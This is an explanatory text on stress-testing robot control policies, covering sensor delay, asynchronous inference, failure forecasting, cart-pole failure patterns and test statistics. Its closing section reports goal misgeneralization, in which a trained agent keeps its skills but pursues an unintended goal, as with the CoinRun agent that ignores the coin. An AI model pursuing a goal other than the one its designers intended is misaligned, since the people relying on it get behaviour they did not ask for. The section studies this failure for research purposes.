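Many recent robot arms use *vision-language-action* policies, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They usually learn by imitation, copying recorded demonstrations without receiving a reward. These networks are slow, but the resulting delay tends not to show up in simulators. The main experiments in *HOMEWARD* (Lyu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) use the standard set-up, in which the simulated world stands still while the policy computes.

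In November 2026, Lyu and colleagues reported tests in which they gave three frozen policies, all trained by imitation, camera images and joint positions that were 0.25 s old. The policies' success rates fell by between 15 and 48 percentage points. On a set of long tasks, the success rate of one policy, π₀, fell from 44.9 to 13.4 per cent.

The camera had also moved from its training position in all of these runs, so they do not show what the delay would cost an otherwise undisturbed robot. Lyu and colleagues had built a program, HOMEWARD, that redraws the image as the original camera would have seen it. With this correction, the same policy's results on the long tasks were:

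| Timing | Success rate of π₀ with corrected images |
|---|---|
| The world stops while the policy computes | 78.3% |
| The arm holds still for 0.25 s before each new plan | 77.3% |
| The arm keeps moving and the policy uses readings 0.25 s old | 26.5% |

Waiting did almost no harm, but acting on old readings ruined the policy. A cart-pole controller that paused for 0.25 s would lose valuable time while the pole fell. A motionless arm stays where it is, so its growth rate λ is effectively zero and λτ does not predict how much delay it can tolerate.

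Delay harms these policies because they plan a *chunk*, a short sequence of movements, from each reading. If the reading is five control steps old, the chunk starts from a position the arm has already left. The arm then repeats movements it has just made and can overshoot its target. Lyu and colleagues did not compensate for the delay, for instance by skipping the outdated part of each chunk, so their figures are for a system without compensation at one length of delay.

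Changed physics may affect an imitation policy less than a changed image does. Chen and colleagues trained a related policy, π₀.₅, on demonstrations of a two-armed robot inserting a battery into a computer mouse. At the largest changes they measured, the policy kept 95 per cent of its nominal performance under altered gravity but only 33 per cent with a blurred image. These percentages are based on how closely the arms followed a recorded demonstration. They are not success rates, because an arm can insert the battery without following the recording closely, and can miss even when it does.

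### Learning while the policy computes

With *asynchronous inference*, a robot arm computes its next chunk of movements while it carries out the current one, so it can avoid both pauses and repeated movements. When the new chunk is ready, the arm skips the movements whose time has passed. The new chunk is still based on an old reading, so the Markov property fails, as it does with a slow sensor.

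*Learning to Act While Waiting* (Zhu, Khalil and colleagues, August 2026) presents a method for this problem. A large policy, trained on demonstrations and then frozen, turns random noise into a chunk of movements. A small second policy learns which noise to supply, using reinforcement learning. The small policy receives the augmented state, which here includes the movements the arm will make before the new chunk begins.

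The small policy also receives a newer reading. The large network uses the noise only after processing the image and the instruction, so the small policy can wait for a second reading. On the real robot, the new chunk began about 0.17 s after the first reading and 0.12 s after the second. If someone moves the target between the two readings, the small policy can still respond.

Zhu and colleagues also prove a limit on what the delay can cost. Let ω be the most that the best policy could lose by choosing each new chunk d steps early, k the length of a chunk in steps, and γ the discount factor. A policy that standard value learning finds from the delayed readings then loses at most

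ω / (1 − γ^(k−d))

compared with the best chunked policy without delay. With γ = 0.99 and chunks of 20 steps, this is about 10ω for a delay of 10 steps and 20ω for a delay of 15. The guarantee is useful when little can go wrong during the delay, as with an arm in a quiet workspace. When disturbances grow quickly, as on a cart-pole, ω itself can be large.

In simulation, the method learned faster and reached higher success rates than the same reinforcement learning without the extra inputs. Removing either the list of movements or the newer reading made the results worse. Zhu and colleagues also tried adding a small correction to each movement based on a completely fresh reading, but this did worse than their method; a fresh reading helps little if the correction can't change the plan enough.

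Because the delay was present in training, these results don't show how the finished policy would do if the network became slower still.

### What hardware adds

Two approaches from 2018 still shape how researchers prepare policies trained in simulation for real machines. Tan and colleagues modelled the actuators and latency of a four-legged robot so that the simulator behaved more like the hardware. Peng and colleagues instead applied domain randomization to the simulator's physics. RobustRLlib delays readings in the style of Tan and colleagues and bases its ranges of physical parameters for the pushing arm on those of Peng and colleagues.

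In a simulator, a tester can run a trial twice from the same starting state, with and without a delay, and attribute the difference to the delay. A real robot never repeats a start exactly, and each trial takes time and can break something. But a simulator contains only the effects someone programmed into it, so a change that is harmless in simulation may still matter on a real robot.

Pausing, for example, was nearly harmless in the simulated tests of Lyu and colleagues. But when Zhu and colleagues made a real two-armed robot stop and compute between chunks, the original policy did poorly, and reinforcement learning became much slower or failed. They attribute this kind of trouble to pauses and jerky movements, which change how the system responds. The comparison shows that a pause can matter in practice, but it does not prove that the simulator was wrong, because the tasks also differed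 and included pushing a power connector onto two pins.

On that robot, the new method raised success from around 40 per cent to nearly 100 per cent within 100 to 125 training episodes on three tasks: fitting the connector, putting a shoe into a narrow bag, and picking up a bag with both arms and setting it straight. The versions without the extra inputs struggled to reach 80 per cent on the connector and bag tasks in the same time. Each point on these learning curves averages only the last ten episodes, so one more failure would lower it by ten percentage points, but the gap is much larger.

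The newer reading mattered less on hardware than in simulation. A version given only the list of upcoming movements did about as well as the full method on two of the three tasks and failed to reach a high success rate only on bag placement. For many tasks, a designer could start with that simpler version.

### Forecasting failures without running the robot

Hardware trials are expensive, so it helps to predict which ones are likely to fail. In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) forecast failures from edited photographs. They studied two grasping policies for a real arm, both trained by imitation on more than 3,000 demonstrations from an automatic motion planner. Each succeeded about 65 per cent of the time in normal conditions.

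Their program, RoboART, takes images from the start of normal episodes and asks an image-editing model to change one thing, such as the lighting or the colour of the table. A second model discards poor edits. RoboART then measures how far each edited image lies from the training images in the policy's own internal representation. It flags images beyond a certain distance as anomalies, and the forecast is

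predicted success rate = 1 − share of images flagged.

Because the policy normally fails about 35 per cent of the time, RoboART sets the distance so that about 35 per cent of ordinary images count as anomalies. If a change raises that share to 90 per cent, RoboART predicts a success rate of 10 per cent.

Majumdar and colleagues checked the forecasts with more than 500 trials on the robot, covering twelve changes and at least 20 episodes per change for each policy:

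| | Policy that also uses a motion planner | Plain diffusion policy |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation between forecast and hardware | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Average error in the predicted success rate | 10 percentage points | 19 percentage points |

RoboART's ranking was accurate enough to be useful. It correctly predicted that changing the table's height would hurt the first policy's performance far more than having a person stand nearby would. On the robot, the new height cut the success rate from about 65 to about 10 per cent, and the person made almost no difference.

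The predicted success rates are less reliable. Majumdar and colleagues describe the errors as roughly what one would expect from only 20 trials. This is fair for the first policy, since chance alone would give even a perfect forecast an average error of up to about 9 points. The forecasts for the second policy were off by an average of 19 points over twelve conditions, about twice that, so chance probably doesn't explain all of the error.

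Majumdar and colleagues also used the forecasts to choose which data to collect. They recorded about 100 new demonstrations in each of the three conditions with the worst forecasts and trained the first policy further. Success rose two- to sevenfold in those conditions and two- to fivefold under other lighting and table colours. It also improved in normal conditions, so part of the gain may come from having more data of any kind. Collecting the same number of demonstrations in randomly chosen conditions would show how much the forecasts contributed.

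RoboART can detect only changes that appear in an image. Majumdar and colleagues give the example of an object that becomes heavier but looks the same. The method would also miss a delay, because an image that is a quarter of a second old looks just like a fresh one. A tester still needs a simulator or the robot itself to test the effects of a weaker motor, a heavier load or a slow sensor.

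## How to recognise a failure and what it shows

Besides the score, a stress test can log the true state, the reading the policy received and the push it output at every step. Two controllers with the same score can fail for opposite reasons, and the full log often shows why each one failed.

### Five patterns in the trajectory

| Pattern | Usual cause | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Swings grow until the pole falls | Late readings combined with strong corrections | Published traces for linear controllers; equations |
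| Constant switching and wide swings, with full reward | Late or noisy readings | A published voltage trace from a physical cart-pole; equations |
| The cart drifts towards the end of the track | Weak control of position, a steady outside force or a sensor offset | Published averages; equations |
| Pushes are too weak or too strong | Changed motor force or mass | Published survival results; equations |
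| The pole falls only after a sudden change | The pole is moving too fast for the new conditions | Equations |

**Growing swings.** Suppose a proportional-derivative (PD) controller pushes with 79 N per radian of lean and 13.7 N per rad/s of angular velocity. Without sensor delay, it brings a tilted standard pole back upright without overshooting. With readings 0.1 s old, the equation of motion has a solution proportional to e^(st) with s = 3.7 + 14.6i. The pole swings from side to side with a period of 0.43 s, and each swing is 2.2 times as large as the one before. A swing of 1 degree is followed by swings of 2.2, 4.9 and 10.8 degrees, and the next one ends the episode.

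This assumes that the motor can deliver any force the controller commands. If the motor is limited to 10 N, the swings stop growing once nearly every push is at full strength. In the linear model of the pole's angle, they settle at about 10 degrees, so a small knock could still end the episode.

*Learning Stable Deep Dynamics Models for Partially Observed or Delayed Dynamical Systems* (2021) includes a recorded example of this kind of instability. On a simulated cart-pole where each force took effect after a 0.05 s delay, a linear-quadratic regulator (LQR) designed without the delay became unstable. A learning method that started from the LQR's gains found others that kept the pole up.

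The moment the push changes direction helps identify this pattern. A well-timed controller starts braking before the pole reaches upright. If the push reverses only after the pole has passed upright, it has been driving the pole outwards, and the next swing will be larger.

A regular outside force can produce similar swings. When Haroon and colleagues applied a 2 Hz torque to a simple pendulum under their classical controller, its typical angular speed was about 20 times the undisturbed value. Changing the delay helps distinguish the two causes, because swings driven by an outside force stay at the force's frequency.

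**Switching with full reward.** Frequent switching alone is not a symptom in a policy that has only two pushes. Long runs of pushes in one direction are more informative. For the simple rule that pushes according to the sign of θ + θ̇/λ, the linear model gives:

| Delay | Time between changes of direction | Largest lean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 s | 0.09 s | 0.8° |
| 0.06 s | 0.14 s | 2.0° |
| 0.08 s | 0.20 s | 3.9° |
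| 0.10 s | 0.27 s | 6.7° |
| 0.12 s | 0.36 s | 11.1° |

The pole settles into these swings, and all of them would score 500 if the cart stayed on the track. In Gymnasium the swings would be somewhat larger, because each push lasts a whole step. Noisy readings can cause much faster switching, which may damage a real motor or cart before the pole falls.

**Drift.** If the pole keeps a constant small lean θ, the cart must accelerate at about gθ to stay under it. An average lean of 0.1 degrees moves the cart 0.86 m in ten seconds without reducing the reward, and takes it off the track after about 17 seconds. A constant 0.1-degree error in the angle sensor could cause this in a policy that ignores the cart's position.

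A policy that responds to position usually settles away from the centre instead. When Haroon and colleagues applied a constant 1 N force to the cart, the classical controller's root-mean-square distance from the centre rose from about 1 cm to 42 cm. These figures are averages over whole episodes, so they do not show how the cart moved during an episode.

**Pushes of the wrong strength.** When pushes are too weak, the pole leans further and further to one side even though every push is in the correct direction. When they are too strong, each correction throws the pole past upright. You can confirm the cause by checking the pole's angular acceleration near upright in the log. On the standard cart-pole, after subtracting gravity's contribution of 15.8θ, each newton should change it by 1.46 rad/s².

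The classical controller that failed at 0.7 times the mass probably overcorrected, but this is an inference because Haroon and colleagues do not give its trajectory.

**Sudden changes.** A controller can cope with a motor that is weak from the start of an episode and still fail when the motor weakens halfway through. With a 0.1 s delay, the simple rule makes the pole swing by 6.7 degrees at 10 N but only 3.4 degrees at 5 N, because the late pushes are weaker. At 10 N, the pole passes upright at about 103 degrees per second. Stopping it before 12 degrees takes at least 6.4 N, even if the controller reverses its push immediately, so the pole falls if the motor drops to 5 N at that moment.

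If the same drop happens when the pole is at the end of its swing, the controller can recover. A tester should therefore vary the moment of the change, and also run the new condition from the start to see whether it is harmful without a sudden change. In the deltatau-audit results, the original policy did even worse when its control period was long throughout than when it lengthened for part of an episode, so the long period was harmful even without a sudden change.

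### Finding the cause

When a controller fails, the tester should first check the test itself for errors. Running the stress-test code with unchanged dynamics and no added sensor delay should reproduce the nominal score. The tester can then check the log of a failed episode.

A tester can check the physics by calculating the next state from each recorded state and push, using the intended constants, and comparing the result with the recorded next state. A mismatch points to inconsistent parameters. To check the delay, the tester can feed the recorded states back into the policy and find the offset at which its choices match the recorded pushes. For a deterministic policy without memory, a five-step delay should give a match at an offset of five throughout. If the match fails only at the start of episodes, the buffer may still hold readings from the previous episode.

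If the test is sound, the next step is to run two reference controllers under the same change. One is a classical controller with state prediction, which should be given the changed pole length, motor force and delay because it is used to test whether the task can be done at all.

The other is a policy retrained under the change. If readings are late, it should receive the augmented state, because a retrained policy that receives only old readings may fail at a task that a better-informed policy could do. In *Acting in Delayed Environments with Non-Stationary Markov Policies*, ignoring the delay gave catastrophic results on a physical control task with a delay of only five steps.

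| Classical controller with prediction | Retrained policy | Likely conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Succeeds | The task is possible and the frozen policy was brittle |
| Succeeds | Fails | The task is possible, but the retraining or the policy's inputs were inadequate |
| Fails | Succeeds | The task is possible, but the classical controller was badly designed |
| Fails | Fails | The task may be impossible, or both controllers may share a problem |

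The third row is easy to overlook. Someone who used only the LQR in the 0.05 s experiment might have concluded that the delay made the cart-pole uncontrollable, even though different gains were enough to control it. For the standard cart-pole, λτ at that delay is only 0.20.

Both of Hou and colleagues' policies collapsed above 1.25 kg, but this does not prove that the task is impossible above that mass. A simulator error may have caused both failures, and the researchers did not test a third controller to find out.

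A proof that the task is impossible has to come from the physics. In the linear model, no controller can recover once θ + θ̇/λ exceeds F/(gM). If the changed conditions push the pole past that limit before any useful reading can arrive, the task is impossible from that start.

Once the tester knows that the policy was brittle, they can undo one change at a time to help find what it could not handle. For example, if a policy fails with a short pole and a delayed sensor, the tester can remove the delay but keep the short pole, then restore the original pole but keep the delay. If the policy passes both tests, the combination caused the failure.

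### From a broken wheel to a verdict

Sometimes a failure has to be judged from incomplete evidence. In *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization*, Xu and Tran (2026) trained a policy in simulation to swing up a hanging pole, then ran it on a real cart-pole without further training. The policy worked in the simulator, but in the laboratory it broke a plastic wheel on the cart, and the researchers stopped the run after about two seconds.

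The recorded motor voltage jumped from −6.5 to 9.1 V within 0.02 s, and later from 8.3 to −6.9 V, also within 0.02 s. The motor's limits were ±10 V. The pole had been swinging up as intended, so the policy's general approach seemed sound, but the cart slipped when it changed direction so abruptly.

Xu and Tran suspected that the violent switching came from sensor noise and differences between the simulator and the machine. When they added noise to the simulated states and commands, they saw similar switching. This makes noise a plausible cause, though it doesn't rule out the other differences.

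The hardware could support some learned control. A separate balancing policy, trained in simulation without noise, recovered on the same machine after taps that moved the pole by up to about 14 degrees. But balancing does not show that swing-up is possible, and Xu and Tran did not run a classical swing-up controller for comparison.

Xu and Tran then retrained the swing-up policy with a low-pass filter, which smooths rapid changes. At each 0.01 s step, the filter moved the voltage only a thirtieth of the way towards the policy's new command, so the voltage could change by at most 0.67 V per step. They also tried several combinations of domain randomization and a *curriculum* that gradually widened the range of the random changes. One of the new policies swung the pole up on the machine, close enough to upright for the balancing policy to take over.

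The task was therefore possible with this hardware, and the original policy was brittle. It is less certain which change fixed it. Policies trained without randomization failed in the laboratory, apparently even with the filter, so smoothing alone was probably not enough. Policies trained with wider randomization failed too. Xu and Tran tested few policies, so luck in training could explain some of the differences.

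### What the scores leave out

The simulated scores of these policies would have been a poor guide to which one to use. Xu and Tran ran each policy 100 times without noise and 100 times with strong noise, and counted how often the pole came close to upright:

| Randomized parameters | Curriculum | Average reward, no noise | Near upright, no noise | Near upright, strong noise | Worked on the machine |
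|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three motor constants, 5% | Yes | −1,371 | 100 | 100 | Yes |
| Four, 10% | Yes | −1,329 | 100 | 88 | No |
| Four, 10% | No | −915 | 0 | 0 | No |
| None, run alongside the two above | No | −1,341 | 100 | 82 | No |
| All, 10% | Yes | −1,331 | 100 | 88 | No |
| All, 10% | No | −1,454 | 100 | 0 | No |
| None, run alongside the two above | No | −1,334 | 100 | 83 | No |

The policy with the best average reward never got the pole up. The reward subtracts 10 points for every step in which the pole hangs straight down, so a motionless pole would lose 7,000 points over a full 700-step run. This policy lost only 915, which suggests that its runs ended early, perhaps because the cart left the track. Xu and Tran's figures contradict their statement that the policy trained with both randomization and a curriculum generally had higher rewards in this comparison.

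Of the six policies that got the pole up without noise, the one that worked on the machine had the second-worst reward. The noisy runs distinguished it from the others much better. One result in the table is doubtful because the policy with all parameters randomized and no curriculum has no successes under strong noise, yet the original results also give it an average time to reach upright.

On the standard cart-pole, the 500-step cap hides both wide swings and slow drift. Recording the pole's largest lean and the cart's furthest distance from the centre shows how close the controller came to failing.

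Very different outcomes can also produce the same average. A controller could have a mean score of 250 because every pole fell after five seconds, or because half stayed up for the full ten and the rest fell almost immediately. The causes would probably differ, because a mixture suggests that the starting state matters.

When Haroon and colleagues reduced a simple pendulum's mass by 30 per cent, the safety filter overrode the policy in 30 per cent of decisions on average, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. Episodes that started near upright went well, while those with larger starting angles needed the filter repeatedly. Plotting every episode against its starting state would make this pattern easy to see.

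A tester should report the raw scores under both nominal and changed conditions, because a percentage of nominal performance, such as the 115 per cent in the deltatau-audit results, does not show what the nominal score was.

### How many episodes are enough

A policy that survives 30 out of 30 episodes may still fail fairly often. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in 30 independent episodes is (1 − p)³⁰. Setting this to 5 per cent gives

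p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095.

After n episodes without a failure, the tester can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only failure rates above roughly 3/n. For 30 episodes, that limit is about 10 per cent. Showing that the rate is below 1 per cent takes 299 episodes without a failure, and showing that it is below 0.1 per cent takes 2,995.

These numbers assume that the starting states are independent draws from the conditions of interest, so identical runs from one start count only once.

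When some runs fail, a *Clopper–Pearson interval* gives the range of success rates that fits the results. It is calculated directly from the binomial distribution, so it also works for small samples. In a blog post about its RoboLab robot benchmark, NVIDIA gives the example of a policy that succeeds in 90 per cent of runs. After 70 runs, the 95 per cent interval is 80.5 to 95.9 per cent. After 1,030 runs, it narrows to 88.0 to 91.8 per cent.

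The same uncertainty affects the pass mark in the example grid, which requires 95 successes in 100 episodes. A policy that fails 10 per cent of the time has a 6 per cent chance of passing, and one that fails 5 per cent of the time has a 38 per cent chance of missing the mark. A single cell with a result close to the pass mark is therefore weak evidence, and a tester should rerun it with new starts before drawing conclusions.

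Testing two controllers from the same starts makes their comparison more precise. Only the starts where one succeeds and the other fails help show which is better. If there are six such starts and the same controller succeeds in all six, two equally good controllers would produce a result this one-sided about 3 per cent of the time.

More episodes cannot make up for too few training runs. If five policies from separate training runs all pass, up to 45 per cent of training runs could still produce a policy that fails, at 95 per cent confidence. These results support a claim about the five policies but are only weak evidence about the algorithm.

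Training runs can differ so widely that their average may not describe individual policies. For comparison, Haroon and colleagues replaced their safety filter with a penalty for unsafe choices. On the simple pendulum, the final policies broke the safety limit 43 per cent of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 49 percentage points. If that figure describes the spread across three training runs, one policy must have broken the limit at least 95 per cent of the time and another at most 16 per cent.

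### What a pass covers

Passing a test is evidence only about the conditions tested. A policy that handles a constant delay of 0.08 s may fail when the delay jumps between 0.02 and 0.14 s, even with the same average. A pass in simulation also does not guarantee a pass on a real machine. Four of Xu and Tran's policies brought the simulated pole near upright in more than 80 of 100 runs with strong noise but failed in the laboratory.

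A fall shows that the controller could not keep the pole up under the tested conditions. It does not show how often those conditions occur or whether a small amount of retraining would help. It also does not mean that the policy had learned a different goal.

### Losing an ability and pursuing the wrong goal

A trained agent can earn a low reward in a new environment because it no longer acts effectively, or because it acts effectively towards the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) calls the first a *capability generalization failure* and the second *goal misgeneralization*. It defines goal misgeneralization as when an agent keeps its abilities in the new environment but appears to optimise a different reward from the one used in training.

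"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" uses CoinRun as its main example, a video game in which an agent avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end, usually ignoring the coin. Going right and getting the coin had earned the same reward in training, so the reward had not favoured the intended goal.

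Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels. The existing levels already varied in layout, and from that variety the agent had learned to handle obstacles but not what the reward depended on.

Langosco and colleagues also proposed a formal test that compares two explanations of an agent's path. One treats the agent as pursuing a goal, and the other treats it as a mechanism that follows its learned rule. In a small grid world, the probability of being goal-directed was 99.99 per cent for an agent that reliably went to the goal's old location, and about 7 per cent for an agent that got stuck after its starting position changed. The calculation requires a list of possible goals and their prior probabilities, and the researchers acknowledge that it soon becomes impractical in larger environments.

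A cart-pole that falls because its sensor is late has the same kind of failure as the agent that got stuck. The aim is still to keep the pole up, but the policy can no longer do it. To test for goal misgeneralization, a designer would need a task with a separate goal that can move. For example, the policy could receive a target position that is always at the centre of the track during training. If the target later moves one metre to the right and the policy still balances the pole at the centre, it has kept its ability but is pursuing the wrong goal. If the pole falls on the way to the target, the policy lacks the ability to get there.

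Slow drift is harder to classify. A policy that keeps the pole upright until the cart runs off the track may have learned only to keep the pole up, which earns almost the same reward as also staying on the track if training episodes end after ten seconds. It may instead respond too weakly to the cart's position. Both faults can produce the same drift, so the drift alone does not show that the policy learned the wrong goal. Longer training episodes would be a sensible remedy in either case.

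In general, the two kinds of failure need different remedies. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives the example of an agent that plans with a learned model of its environment. A more accurate model would probably reduce failures of ability, but an agent with the wrong idea of reward would use it to pursue the wrong goal more effectively. Similarly, adding state prediction to a cart-pole policy can correct for sensor delay. If the policy balances the pole in the wrong place, state prediction would not fix that and might help keep the pole there.
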